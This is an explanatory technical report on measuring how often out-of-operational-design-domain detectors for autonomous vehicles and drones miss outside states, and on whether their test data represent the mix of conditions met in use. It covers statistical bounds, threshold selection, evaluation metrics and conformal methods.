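# Measuring how often an out-of-domain detector fails, and whether its test data represent states outside the operational design domain

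## What an out-of-domain detector does and how it can fail

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as places, weather, light and traffic, in which an automated system is designed to work. The idea comes from automated driving, and aviation has since adopted it. An outside state is a condition of the system and its surroundings that falls beyond the ODD's stated limits. An out-of-domain detector decides, during operation, whether the vehicle, aircraft or robot is in an outside state, so that something safer can take over.

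In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These limits can depend on one another. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vehicle that can drive through fog only if visibility is at least 10 metres, it is daytime and the speed is below 60 mph.

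Suppose the authorities have approved a low-speed shuttle in a small town for daylight, clear air, snow-free roads and mapped streets. Its operator plans around the forecast and the sunset, but the shuttle still spends 0.05% of its running time in dense fog, on snow, in darkness or among roadworks that are missing from its map. That share is its exposure, written *q*. If the shuttle runs 3,000 hours a year, it spends an hour and a half outside its domain. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) assumes the same share in a worked example about a stop-sign recogniser meant for German roads.

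### Why evidence gathered inside stops at the boundary

Suppose testers drive the shuttle for a year in clear daylight, on bare roads and with a correct map, and nobody gets hurt. The results help them estimate the probability of harm under those conditions, but not the probability of harm in fog. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues treat autonomous operation as assured only inside the defined domain. Kläs and colleagues go further and set the probability of a safety-related failure outside the domain to 1 in their calculations, because nobody can test a representative sample of the endless variety of conditions there.

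That is a convention for handling ignorance. Real systems don't necessarily fail every time outside their domain, but they can perform much worse there. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) flew a camera drone whose neural network looked for people on a landing site, using mannequins in place of people. The network's domain was an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of its normal angle. The team deliberately broke these limits on some flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. In a random sample of 587 images from all the flights, the network detected 51% of the mannequins. It detected 87% in the images from inside the domain, so it must have detected less than 51% in those from outside.

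The decline can also be abrupt. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022), a paper on the software of an autonomous racing car, describes many algorithms as prone to complete failure when conditions slightly violate the assumptions behind the ODD. For example, a motion planner with hard constraints may have no permitted solution left.

### Outside, unfamiliar, or likely to go wrong

"Outside the ODD", "unlike the training data" and "likely to make the model err" are three different properties, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A detector built for one of them can do badly at detecting another.

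Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, separate them with a picture of nested regions. The largest region, W, holds everything the system could possibly meet in the world. Inside it lies C, the ODD. Inside C lies M, the part of the domain that the trained model covers, and M has holes in it, labelled B, where the model gets things wrong. Their example is a traffic-sign recogniser for the European market:

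| Region | Traffic sign | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In W, outside C | A Chinese sign | The system is beyond its ODD |
| In C, outside M | A rare European sign, present in only a few training images | The data were too thin |
| In B, a hole in M | A sign the model failed to learn because its developers chose the training settings for the best overall score | The training fell short |

An ordinary European stop sign, photographed thousands of times for training, would sit safely in M.

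Researchers use the term "out of distribution" (OOD) inconsistently. Hodge and colleagues call both the rare sign and the unlearned sign out of distribution with respect to the model. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use the term only for data unlike the training set and treat the model's failures on familiar data as a separate category. This report follows the second usage because it is clearer, so an OOD input is one unlike the data a model was trained on, whether it comes from inside or outside the ODD.

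Inputs can be OOD even when a flight meets all its flight limits. On the last drone flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Altitude, speed and camera angle stayed within the limits, but the images were unlike those from the other flights. A measure of how many edges a picture contains never rose above 0.01, whereas it had never fallen below 0.1 before. Training data can also include states outside the domain, which makes those states familiar to the model. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of their 12,212 aircraft-landing images for training a runway detector met the domain's limits on position and attitude. They removed the rest, which would have made the model familiar with many states outside the domain.

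If the shuttle used a detector for unfamiliar images as its out-of-domain detector, it would stop unnecessarily for a carnival parade on a sunny afternoon. The parade is inside the domain, but the training set has no images of giant papier-mâché heads. The shuttle would also drive on through snow, which is outside the domain, if the developers had included winter footage from another town in the training set, because the detector would then treat snow as familiar.

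Being outside the domain does not guarantee errors either. Dario and colleagues removed the non-compliant images before training and then tested the runway detector on 2,212 new images. Their reported rates imply that it erred on about 22% of the images from outside the position limits and about 20% of those from inside. Unlike the drone's limits, the landing limits did not mark a real drop in performance. Whether a model starts to fail at a boundary depends on who set the boundary and why, but the operator must comply with the approval either way.

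### One input, two states

A state is a fact about the world or the machine, such as that there is fog, that the road is closed or that the map is a week old. A detector receives only sensor readings, which leave out much of the state. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out that a vehicle's sensors may measure only some of the attributes that describe where it is operating.

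Because of this, the same input can come from inside or outside the domain. The shuttle's camera records cones, a barrier and a closed lane. The shuttle is inside its domain if the roadworks are on the map, and outside it if they are not. The images can be identical in both cases because the camera does not record what is on the map. A detector that uses only the image must then give the same answer both times, and one of those answers will be wrong. Training cannot fix this, but a further source of information can, in this case a comparison between the barrier's position and the map.

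Dario and colleagues' experiment contains a second case involving fog, which their domain excludes. To make harder test images, they added artificial fog to the pictures without changing the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. A check on position therefore passes both the foggy approach and the clear one.

Readings taken over time can help a detector. For example, a minute of steadily fading contrast is better evidence of fog than a single grey frame. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a monitor that uses a sequence of observations to predict whether a system is about to leave its domain.

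Sometimes it is unclear whether a state is inside the domain. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a farm robot whose domain includes rain but not snow. While it works in heavy rain, the temperature drops and the rain turns to sleet, then snow. This description of the domain doesn't specify when the robot has left it. Somebody has to set a measurable limit before anybody can count a detector's mistakes. For the shuttle's dense fog, the limit could be visibility under 100 metres.

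### From sensor reading to fallback

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold, which is a fixed cutoff. On the drone, the input is a camera frame. The software computes the frame's brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy, which is a measure of how varied the pixel values are. It then combines these four numbers into one score, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the frame is from the bulk of the training images, allowing for how the four numbers vary together. The frame counts as normal if its score is below the threshold. A switch treats the person detector's output as trustworthy only if this image check and the separate checks on flight conditions both pass.

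The last step is the fallback action. In the drone project, the system warned a human pilot; Torens and colleagues had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot. Kläs and colleagues list the usual options as slowing down, asking a driver to take over, switching to a cruder algorithm with a proven safety record, or performing a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a state of minimal risk. The right choice depends on how the system left its domain. As Hawkins and colleagues observe, a submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car cannot change extreme weather. The shuttle can pull over in fog, but pulling over among unmapped roadworks might put it in front of an excavator.

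Engineers can produce the score in two ways. One is to measure the condition directly. The drone compared its altitude, speed and position with fixed limits, and the shuttle could do the same for darkness with a light sensor. These checks follow explicit rules, so they can be verified and certified. When no sensor measures the condition itself, engineers may be able to use a substitute. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that relies on the rain sensor of its windscreen wipers and treats rapid wiping as the boundary of its domain. The wipers switch to rapid at a rainfall below the domain's limit, so the car detects the boundary early.

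A direct check covers only the condition it measures. For their German stop-sign recogniser, Kläs and colleagues assumed that half of all out-of-scope use happens because the car has crossed the border, and that a satellite position check catches 99% of those cases. Under these assumptions, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. It misses cases with any other cause, such as redesigned signs or new kinds of building.

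The other way is to learn from data what normal images look like and score each new image by how much it differs from them. The drone's four image statistics are a simple version. A more elaborate one uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress images and rebuild them, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unusual image. Learned detectors can respond to conditions for which nobody wrote a rule. They suit fog and snow cover on the shuttle's route, which a camera records but a light sensor or a position fix does not. However, nobody can tell from the design how often such a detector will be wrong, so its error rate has to be measured.

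### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A detector can be wrong in two ways. It can accept an outside state as inside, which is a miss, or reject a state that is inside the domain, which is a false alarm. Let *S* be the score, with high values meaning "probably outside", and let *t* be the threshold at or above which the detector rejects. Then

miss rate: *m*(*t*) = P(*S* < *t* | the state is outside)

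false-alarm rate: *f*(*t*) = P(*S* ≥ *t* | the state is inside)

Each rate is conditional on whether the system is actually inside or outside the domain. If every outside state scored higher than every inside one, a threshold between the two groups would bring both rates to zero. In practice the scores overlap, partly because different states can produce the same input. Raising *t* then lets more outside states through but causes fewer unnecessary stops, and lowering it does the opposite.

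Some invented numbers for the shuttle show how lopsided the trade is. In a year it spends 90 minutes outside its domain and nearly 180,000 minutes inside. Say that at a threshold of 60 the detector misses 10% of the outside minutes and rejects 1% of the inside ones. That makes 9 minutes of undetected fog, snow, darkness and roadworks, and 30 hours of needless stops. At a threshold of 80 it misses 40% and rejects 0.1%: 36 undetected minutes, 3 hours of needless stops. The operator will certainly notice 30 hours of stranded passengers and may never notice the extra 27 minutes, so there is a standing temptation to move the threshold up. (How much those minutes add to the total risk is a separate calculation.)

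Engineers who worry more about misses build in a margin. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but whose limit is set at 12 km/h. Adding detectors and stopping when any one of them raises an alarm also reduces misses. Dario and colleagues ran three monitors in series on their landing images. The monitors rejected about half of the images on which the runway detector erred, but they also rejected images it had read correctly, which made up 31% of the whole test set. The researchers judged the remaining availability too low for a safety-critical system.

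That 31% is not a false-alarm rate in the sense defined above, because Dario and colleagues score a rejection by whether the runway detector was right, not by whether the aircraft was inside its domain. In the lightest artificial fog, their image monitor rejected 40% of the pictures. The runway detector had been right about most of those, so most of the rejections counted against the monitor. But fog is outside the domain, so for an out-of-domain detector all of those rejections are correct, and the failures are the other 60% of the foggy pictures, which it accepted.

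Timing also makes failures harder to count. A detector that recognises fog half a minute late is wrong for that half minute, and one that switches rapidly between "inside" and "outside" at the boundary may be useless even if it is right on average. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to examine misses and false alarms, along with recognition that comes too early or too late and verdicts that last too long or not long enough.

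The miss rate is also harder to measure than the false-alarm rate. Developers have plenty of data from inside the domain, so they can run a detector on it and count the false alarms. To count misses, they need states from outside the domain that are about as varied as those the detector will meet in real use. Kläs and colleagues argue that no such dataset exists for learned detectors. They say that two of these detectors can be compared with each other, but that there is "no reasonable way" to justify an absolute figure for how much either will catch. They still recommend using learned detectors as a last line of defence, but consider it questionable to give them any credit in a numerical safety argument.

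## How the error rate is calculated from test data

Suppose the shuttle's operator does have a suitable dataset of outside states, with dense fog, snow, darkness and unmapped roadworks in the proportions in which the shuttle meets them. Whether anyone can obtain such data is a separate question. With the data in hand, measuring the miss rate takes four steps:

1. The developers fix the detector, including its threshold, and stop changing it.
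2. Testers run it on verification data, which are labelled samples that the developers never used for training or tuning. For the miss rate, every sample must come from an outside state, such as fog with visibility under 100 metres.
3. The testers count the misses.
4. They calculate an upper bound on the miss rate from the number of misses and the number of samples.

The error rate applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. If the developers retrain the detector or change its threshold afterwards, the testers have to start the measurement again.

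### From a count of misses to an upper bound

If the detector misses *x* of *n* samples, *x*/*n* estimates its miss rate. When *x* is zero, this estimate is also zero, which is not credible because a detector that misses one outside state in 5,000 will usually miss none of 1,000 samples.

A better approach is to ask how high the true miss rate could be before such a good result became surprising. If the miss rate is *m* and the samples are independent, the detector catches all *n* of them with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small number *a*, such as 5%, and solving for *m* gives

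*m* ≤ 1 − *a*^(1/*n*), at confidence 1 − *a*

For 3,000 independent samples without a miss, the bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%. A detector with a higher miss rate than that would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. (Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do in one's head.)

The same reasoning works when there are some misses. The upper bound is then the value of *m* at which *x* or fewer misses would have probability *a*:

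Σ C(*n*, *k*) *m*ᵏ (1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = *a*, summing over *k* from 0 to *x*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calls exact because its coverage never falls below the stated level. In other words, if testers repeated the whole test many times, the bound would fall below the true miss rate at most 5% of the time. Statistical software finds it as the 1 − *a* quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*. For 3,000 independent samples it gives:

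| Misses | Observed miss rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

Many publications, including *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), give a two-sided version instead. This version splits *a* between a lower and an upper limit, so the zero-miss formula becomes 1 − (*a*/2)^(1/*n*) and the bound for 3,000 samples with no misses rises to 0.12%. The one-sided version is the natural choice for a safety argument, which needs only the upper limit, but anyone reporting a bound should state which version they used.

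The Wald interval, the approximate interval in most introductory textbooks, is useless here because it has zero width when there are no misses, as if the error rate were known to be exactly zero. Thulin compares the exact two-sided interval with three better approximations and finds it longer by about 1/*n*. With 3,000 samples, that is about 0.03 percentage points, a small increase in width for guaranteed coverage.

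Collecting enough samples is a much bigger burden. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 independent samples without a miss, and showing one below 0.01% takes 29,956. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, would still have a 78% chance of failing the 2,995-sample test by missing at least once. To give it roughly a four-in-five chance of passing, the testers would need about 19,400 samples and would have to allow up to 12 misses. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) plans tests of a car's perception system this way, using exact one-sided intervals and requiring an 80% chance of passing.

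### Three thousand frames from thirty drives

All of these figures assume independent samples, and video frames are rarely independent. Suppose the 3,000 samples are frames from 30 drives through outside states, 100 from each. If the detector recognises the fog in one frame, it will probably recognise it in the next, because the shuttle has moved only a metre or two and little else has changed, so most of the frames add little new information.

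Vets have the same trouble with cows. Animals in one herd resemble each other, so testing 100 cows from one farm reveals less about a region than testing one cow on each of 100 farms. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*

Here *b* is the number of samples per group and *ρ* is the correlation between samples in the same group, which for the shuttle is the correlation between misses on frames from the same drive. Dividing the number of samples by *D* gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. With *b* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.5, *D* is 50.5, so the 3,000 frames count as about 59 independent samples. The upper bound on the miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

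| Correlation within a drive | Design effect | Equivalent independent samples | Upper bound with no misses, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 504 | 0.59% |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 144 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the bound six times worse. In teaching research, where the groups are seminar classes, most correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Consecutive frames of the same fog bank are probably more alike than students in the same seminar.

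Taking more frames from the same drives barely increases the equivalent number of samples. If the testers take 200 frames from each drive instead of 100 and *ρ* stays at 0.5, that number rises from 59.4 to 59.7. Driving 60 times instead of 30 doubles it.

These bounds are approximate, because the design effect was made to describe the variance of an estimate, not for the zero-miss formula. Testers also can't estimate *ρ* from a test without misses, because every frame has the same result. They can avoid this problem by counting drives instead of frames. If none of 30 independent drives contains a miss, then at 95% confidence at most 9.5% of such drives would contain one. If each drive contributes the same number of frames, the share of frames that the detector misses can't be higher than the share of drives that contain a miss. So 9.5% is also an upper bound on the miss rate per frame, however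 correlated the frames within a drive are.

Some driving researchers already treat the drive as the unit. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, but the frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. To calculate confidence intervals, the paper draws 150 scenes at random with replacement, keeps all the frames of each scene, recalculates the result, and repeats this 2,000 times. This accounts for the correlation without an estimate of *ρ*. It doesn't help when the test contains no misses, because every redrawn sample also contains none.

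### Choosing the threshold on the test data

The first step of the procedure, fixing the threshold beforehand, is easy to skip. If the testers instead run the detector on the outside data first and then set the threshold at the lowest score they find, the detector will miss nothing in the test. This would be true even if its scores were random numbers, although it would then also reject nearly every inside state. The observed miss rate of zero therefore underestimates the true miss rate.

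The 0.1% upper bound still holds in this special case, where the threshold is the lowest test score. The threshold lets through more than a share *m* of outside states only if none of the *n* test samples came from the lowest-scoring share *m*, which has probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ, as before. This works only because the rule for choosing the threshold doesn't depend on the results. The bound fails if the testers try many settings and keep the one with the best result. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each have a true miss rate of 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 samples without a miss. If their misses are independent of each other, there is a 64% chance that at least one version does so, and the developers will be tempted to submit that one.

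Research papers often use measures that include this kind of selection. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports a "detection error", defined as the lowest error rate achievable at any threshold. The measure also weights the two kinds of error equally, as if half of all inputs were unfamiliar, whereas the shuttle is outside its domain for one minute in 2,000. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses "detection error" to mean the error at one fixed threshold, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable.

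Researchers also commonly choose a new threshold for each test set. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, show what this can hide. They used three sets of unfamiliar images to test ODIN, an OOD detector, on a network trained with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. For each test set, they found the threshold at which the miss rate and the false-alarm rate were equal. Both rates were 4.71% for a set of general photographs and 18.51% for a set of house numbers.

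But a system in use has only one threshold, because no one can know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input it will receive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also used the familiar images alone to set a threshold that gives 5% false alarms. At that threshold, ODIN missed 50.92% of the house numbers. The threshold chosen for the general photographs allows slightly fewer false alarms, so it must miss at least as many house numbers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold on either familiar data or a separate set of unfamiliar data, then using it for every test set.

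### AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95%

Most published results are for OOD detectors, so their two classes are familiar and unfamiliar inputs rather than states inside and outside the operational design domain. Researchers usually summarise these results with two measures, neither of which gives the miss rate needed for a safety argument.

One measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, describes the measure as independent of the threshold. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing methods, but it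 doesn't give the miss rate of a deployed detector, which depends on the particular threshold used.

Two shuttle detectors with the same AUROC can miss very different shares of outside states. In an imaginary example, Detector A gives 90% of outside states a higher score than any inside state, and the other 10% a lower score than any inside state. Detector B gives every outside state the same score, which is higher than the scores of 90% of inside states and lower than those of the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 90%. If each threshold is set so that the detector rejects 1% of inside states, Detector A misses 10% of outside states and Detector B misses all of them.

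Real detectors are less extreme, but the gap can still be large. On the house numbers, ODIN had an AUROC of 89.90% but missed half of them at a 5% false alarm rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose another summary measure, which averages both error rates over the whole range of thresholds and so favors detectors whose scores are well separated. They advise researchers to also report the two error rates at a fixed threshold.

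The second measure, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR95), does use one threshold, but its meaning depends on which class counts as positive, and researchers disagree about that. The ODIN paper, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treats familiar inputs as positive, as do *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, *OpenOOD* (2022), *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). A false positive is then an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts, so FPR95 in these papers is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

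*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats unfamiliar inputs as positives, so a false positive is a false alarm. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use the same convention, as does *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024). Under this convention, FPR95 is the false-alarm rate, not the miss rate, at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

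*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the two conventions. It calls unfamiliar images positive but sets the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of familiar images correctly. Under these definitions, every detector would have a false-positive rate of 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the share of unfamiliar images that the detector mistakes for familiar ones.

Even where FPR95 is a miss rate, it may understate the miss rate in use. A detector that accepts 95% of inside states rejects the other 5%, which for the shuttle would mean 150 hours of needless stops a year. The operator would choose a higher threshold to avoid this, and the miss rate at that threshold would be no lower than the published figure and probably higher.

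### Why inside data can bound false alarms but not misses

Testers can also apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the plentiful data from inside the domain, counting false alarms instead of misses. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that derive guarantees from scores, uses data from inside the domain to set the detector's threshold.

The developers set aside a calibration sample of, say, 9,999 images from inside the domain and record each image's score. For a new image, the software counts the calibration images that score at least as high, adds one, and divides by 10,000. The result is called a p-value. If the new image also comes from inside the domain, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 10,000 scores, so the chance that its p-value is 1% or less is at most 1%. Rejecting images with p-values of 1% or less therefore keeps the false-alarm rate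 at or below 1%.

This holds on average over all the calibration samples the developers could have drawn. With the one sample they have, the true false-alarm rate may be somewhat higher or lower. Novello and colleagues demonstrated this with over 500,000 house-number images, this time as the familiar class. They drew 53 separate calibration samples of 10,000 images, aimed for a 10% false-alarm rate each time, and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The measured rates varied as the theory predicts. Under the theory, about 95% of such samples give a rate between 9.4% and 10.6%.

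A developer who wants more certainty can use a stricter correction. Novello and colleagues apply one that, with a chosen confidence, avoids underestimating the false-alarm rate at any threshold. At 99% confidence, this usually lowers AUROC by one or two percentage points. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.69% on a standard test. They corrected only the false-alarm rate, so the detection rate in the same calculation is still the raw fraction of unfamiliar test images that the detector caught.

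The conformal guarantee requires the calibration images and new images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy this. A shuttle calibrated in June and running in November may not, because low autumn sun is inside its domain but absent from the calibration sample. Consecutive frames can also violate exchangeability. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a conformal monitor that checks a sliding window for runs of small p-values, applied to an emergency-braking system in a driving simulator. Koutsoukos acknowledges that p-values from successive frames aren't guaranteed to be independent or uniformly distributed. His method assumes exchangeability only over a short window, in which the frames differ mainly by random noise.

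The conformal guarantee bounds the false-alarm rate on images from inside the domain. It does not bound the miss rate, even when exchangeability holds perfectly. For example, a detector that ignores the camera and rejects 1% of images at random has a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, which meets the guarantee, but it misses 99% of the fog. The miss rate depends on how the detector scores fog, which nobody can learn from images of clear days.

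### Guarantees that claim more

Some researchers have also sought theoretical guarantees on detection errors, usually "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, which state that with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the choice of sample, the error rate is at most *ε*. Prashant and Easwaran (2022), in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, offer one for detectors based on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a probability distribution over a few hidden features. They draw samples from the distribution of those features, count how often the samples violate limits derived by conformal methods, and turn the count into a bound on the detection error for unfamiliar inputs. They check the bound on images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

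An error bound estimated from samples applies to the distribution they came from. Here the samples come from a distribution over the network's own hidden features, so the bound holds for real fog only if the detector errs on fog no more often than on those samples. That is a substantial assumption about data from outside the operational design domain, and simulator tests can check it only for the simulated conditions.

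Every method needs some assumption of this kind. If a detector accepts at least some images, every outside state could produce images like those. The miss rate would then be 100%, but the inside data would be unchanged. The shuttle's unmapped roadworks come close to this case, since they can look identical to mapped ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which develops a PAC theory of the problem, concludes that there might be no algorithm that learns to detect OOD inputs in every scenario. It also finds some scenarios in which learning is possible and gives conditions for them.

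The Clopper–Pearson bound is a PAC guarantee. For 3,000 samples with no detector failures, *ε* is 0.1% and *δ* is 5%. The bound doesn't require a theory of what fog looks like or how the detector works, but the samples must be independent and come from the same mix of states outside the operational design domain that the shuttle will meet on the road.

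## Why the test data must represent the outside states met in use

A detector misses some kinds of outside state more often than others, so its overall miss rate depends on how often each kind occurs. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 0.2% of cases of fog, 1% of snow, 5% of darkness and 60% of unmapped roadworks, which look much like mapped ones. The testers don't know these figures.

Let *w*ₖ be the share of outside running time that kind *k* takes up in real use, and let *m*ₖ be the probability that the detector accepts a state of that kind as inside. The shares *w*ₖ are the operational mix and add up to 1. The miss rate in use is

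*m* = Σ *w*ₖ *m*ₖ

A test set has its own shares, *v*ₖ. If the detector misses each kind as often in the test as in use, the observed miss rate settles at the following value as the testers add samples:

*r* = Σ *v*ₖ *m*ₖ

The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to *r*. It also applies to *m* if the test data are representative, meaning that *v*ₖ equals *w*ₖ for every kind and that the samples of each kind resemble the states of that kind met in use. If the test data are not representative, *r* and *m* can agree only by chance.

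Suppose the testers have plenty of fog footage, some snow, a little darkness and no roadworks:

| Kind of outside state | Miss rate | Share of test | Adds to test rate | Share of use | Adds to rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.2% | 60% | 0.12% | 40% | 0.08% |
| Snow | 1% | 30% | 0.30% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Darkness | 5% | 10% | 0.50% | 20% | 1.00% |
| Unmapped roadworks | 60% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 9.00% |
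| All | | 100% | 0.92% | 100% | 10.33% |

The test result implies that the detector misses about 50 seconds of the 90 minutes a year that the shuttle spends outside its operational design domain. It actually misses more than nine minutes, eight of them in roadworks.

More data of the same kind moves the upper bound further from the true miss rate of 10.3%. With 28 misses in 3,000 independent samples, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.28%. With 2,760 misses in 300,000 samples, it falls to 0.95%.

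### How far apart the two rates can be

The difference between the rates is

*m* − *r* = Σ (*w*ₖ − *v*ₖ) *m*ₖ

Take the kinds that are scarcer in the test than in use. No miss rate exceeds 1, so these kinds can add at most their total shortfall, the sum of *w*ₖ − *v*ₖ over those kinds. All the other kinds add zero or less. The rate in use therefore exceeds the test rate by at most the total shortfall. Swapping *w* and *v* gives the same limit in the other direction, because both sets of shares add up to 1 and the total shortfall must equal the total excess. Each is half the sum of the absolute differences, so

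|*m* − *r*| ≤ ½ Σ |*w*ₖ − *v*ₖ|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two mixes. For the shuttle, the share of darkness in the test data is 10 percentage points too low and the share of roadworks is 15 points too low, so the distance is 25 points. If the test rate is 0.92%, we can therefore conclude only that the rate in use is at most 25.92%. The difference between the two rates reaches its limit when the detector misses every state of the kinds that the test under-represents and none of the kinds that it over-represents. If the detector missed the same fraction of every kind, the two rates would be equal whatever the proportions.

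Testers who know the operational mix can do better by measuring each kind separately and applying the weights *w*ₖ themselves. Fog, snow and darkness then contribute 1.33%. With no samples of roadworks, the testers have to assume that the detector misses all of them, which adds 15% and gives a worst-case bound of 16.3%. (A real calculation would use an upper bound for each tested kind in place of its true miss rate, and would be somewhat higher.)

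Testers who know the weights also need not match the mix of states met in use. They can collect extra samples of roadworks, where the detector performs poorly, and use the weights to correct for this afterwards.

All of this assumes that the detector misses each kind as often in the test as in use. Suppose the test contains only thick fog, but most real fog in the town is just below the 100-metre visibility limit, and the detector misses 10% of that. Fog then adds 4% to the rate in use instead of 0.08%, even if its share of the test is exactly right. If *r*ₖ is the miss rate for kind *k* in the test, the full difference is

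*m* − *r* = Σ (*w*ₖ − *v*ₖ) *m*ₖ + Σ *v*ₖ (*m*ₖ − *r*ₖ)

and the total variation distance limits only the first sum.

The testers could treat thick and thin fog as separate kinds, but they would then need a weight and enough samples for each. Splitting the kinds too finely makes the bound useless. If every kind were a single image, the detector would treat each kind identically in the test and in use, but the test set and a year of driving would share almost no images, so the distance would be close to 1.

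### The mix depends on the operator

In software engineering, a program's operational profile describes how people will use it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, treat the profile as a probability distribution over all the inputs a component can receive. They measure a classifier's reliability by the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from that distribution. A detector's miss rate is the same sort of measure, restricted to the part of the profile outside the operational design domain.

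Users' behaviour also affects the miss rate, because it shapes the profile. Suppose the shuttle's operator starts cancelling services when bad weather is forecast, which avoids 90% of the fog and snow. Darkness and roadworks now make up most of the remaining 37 outside minutes, so the miss rate rises from 10.3% to 24% even though the detector is unchanged. The undetected time falls slightly, from 9.3 to 9.0 minutes. Anyone comparing the two miss rates without knowing the mix of outside states behind each would conclude that the detector had got much worse.

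Testing against an operational profile is standard practice for conventional software. Dong and colleagues found it at an early stage for machine learning, with only two recent works that explicitly considered the profile in testing. They also distinguish testing that assesses reliability from testing that looks for faults. Testing the shuttle's detector on the hardest roadworks the developers can find is a good way to improve it, but the miss rate on those roadworks doesn't estimate the rate in use. It isn't a safe upper bound either, since the developers may have overlooked something harder.

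### What can be wrong with the samples

**Samples from inside the ODD.** Suppose the shuttle's test set has the right mix, except that 5% of its samples come from clear days inside the domain. The detector correctly accepts 99% of those samples, but the testers count each acceptance as a miss, so the measured rate rises from 10.3% to 14.8%. If the stray samples instead show carnival parades inside the domain, and the detector rejects all of them, the measured rate falls to 9.8% because the testers count these false alarms as correct detections.

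People can easily confuse unfamiliar inputs with outside states when they label test data. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) calls for methods that tell the two apart.

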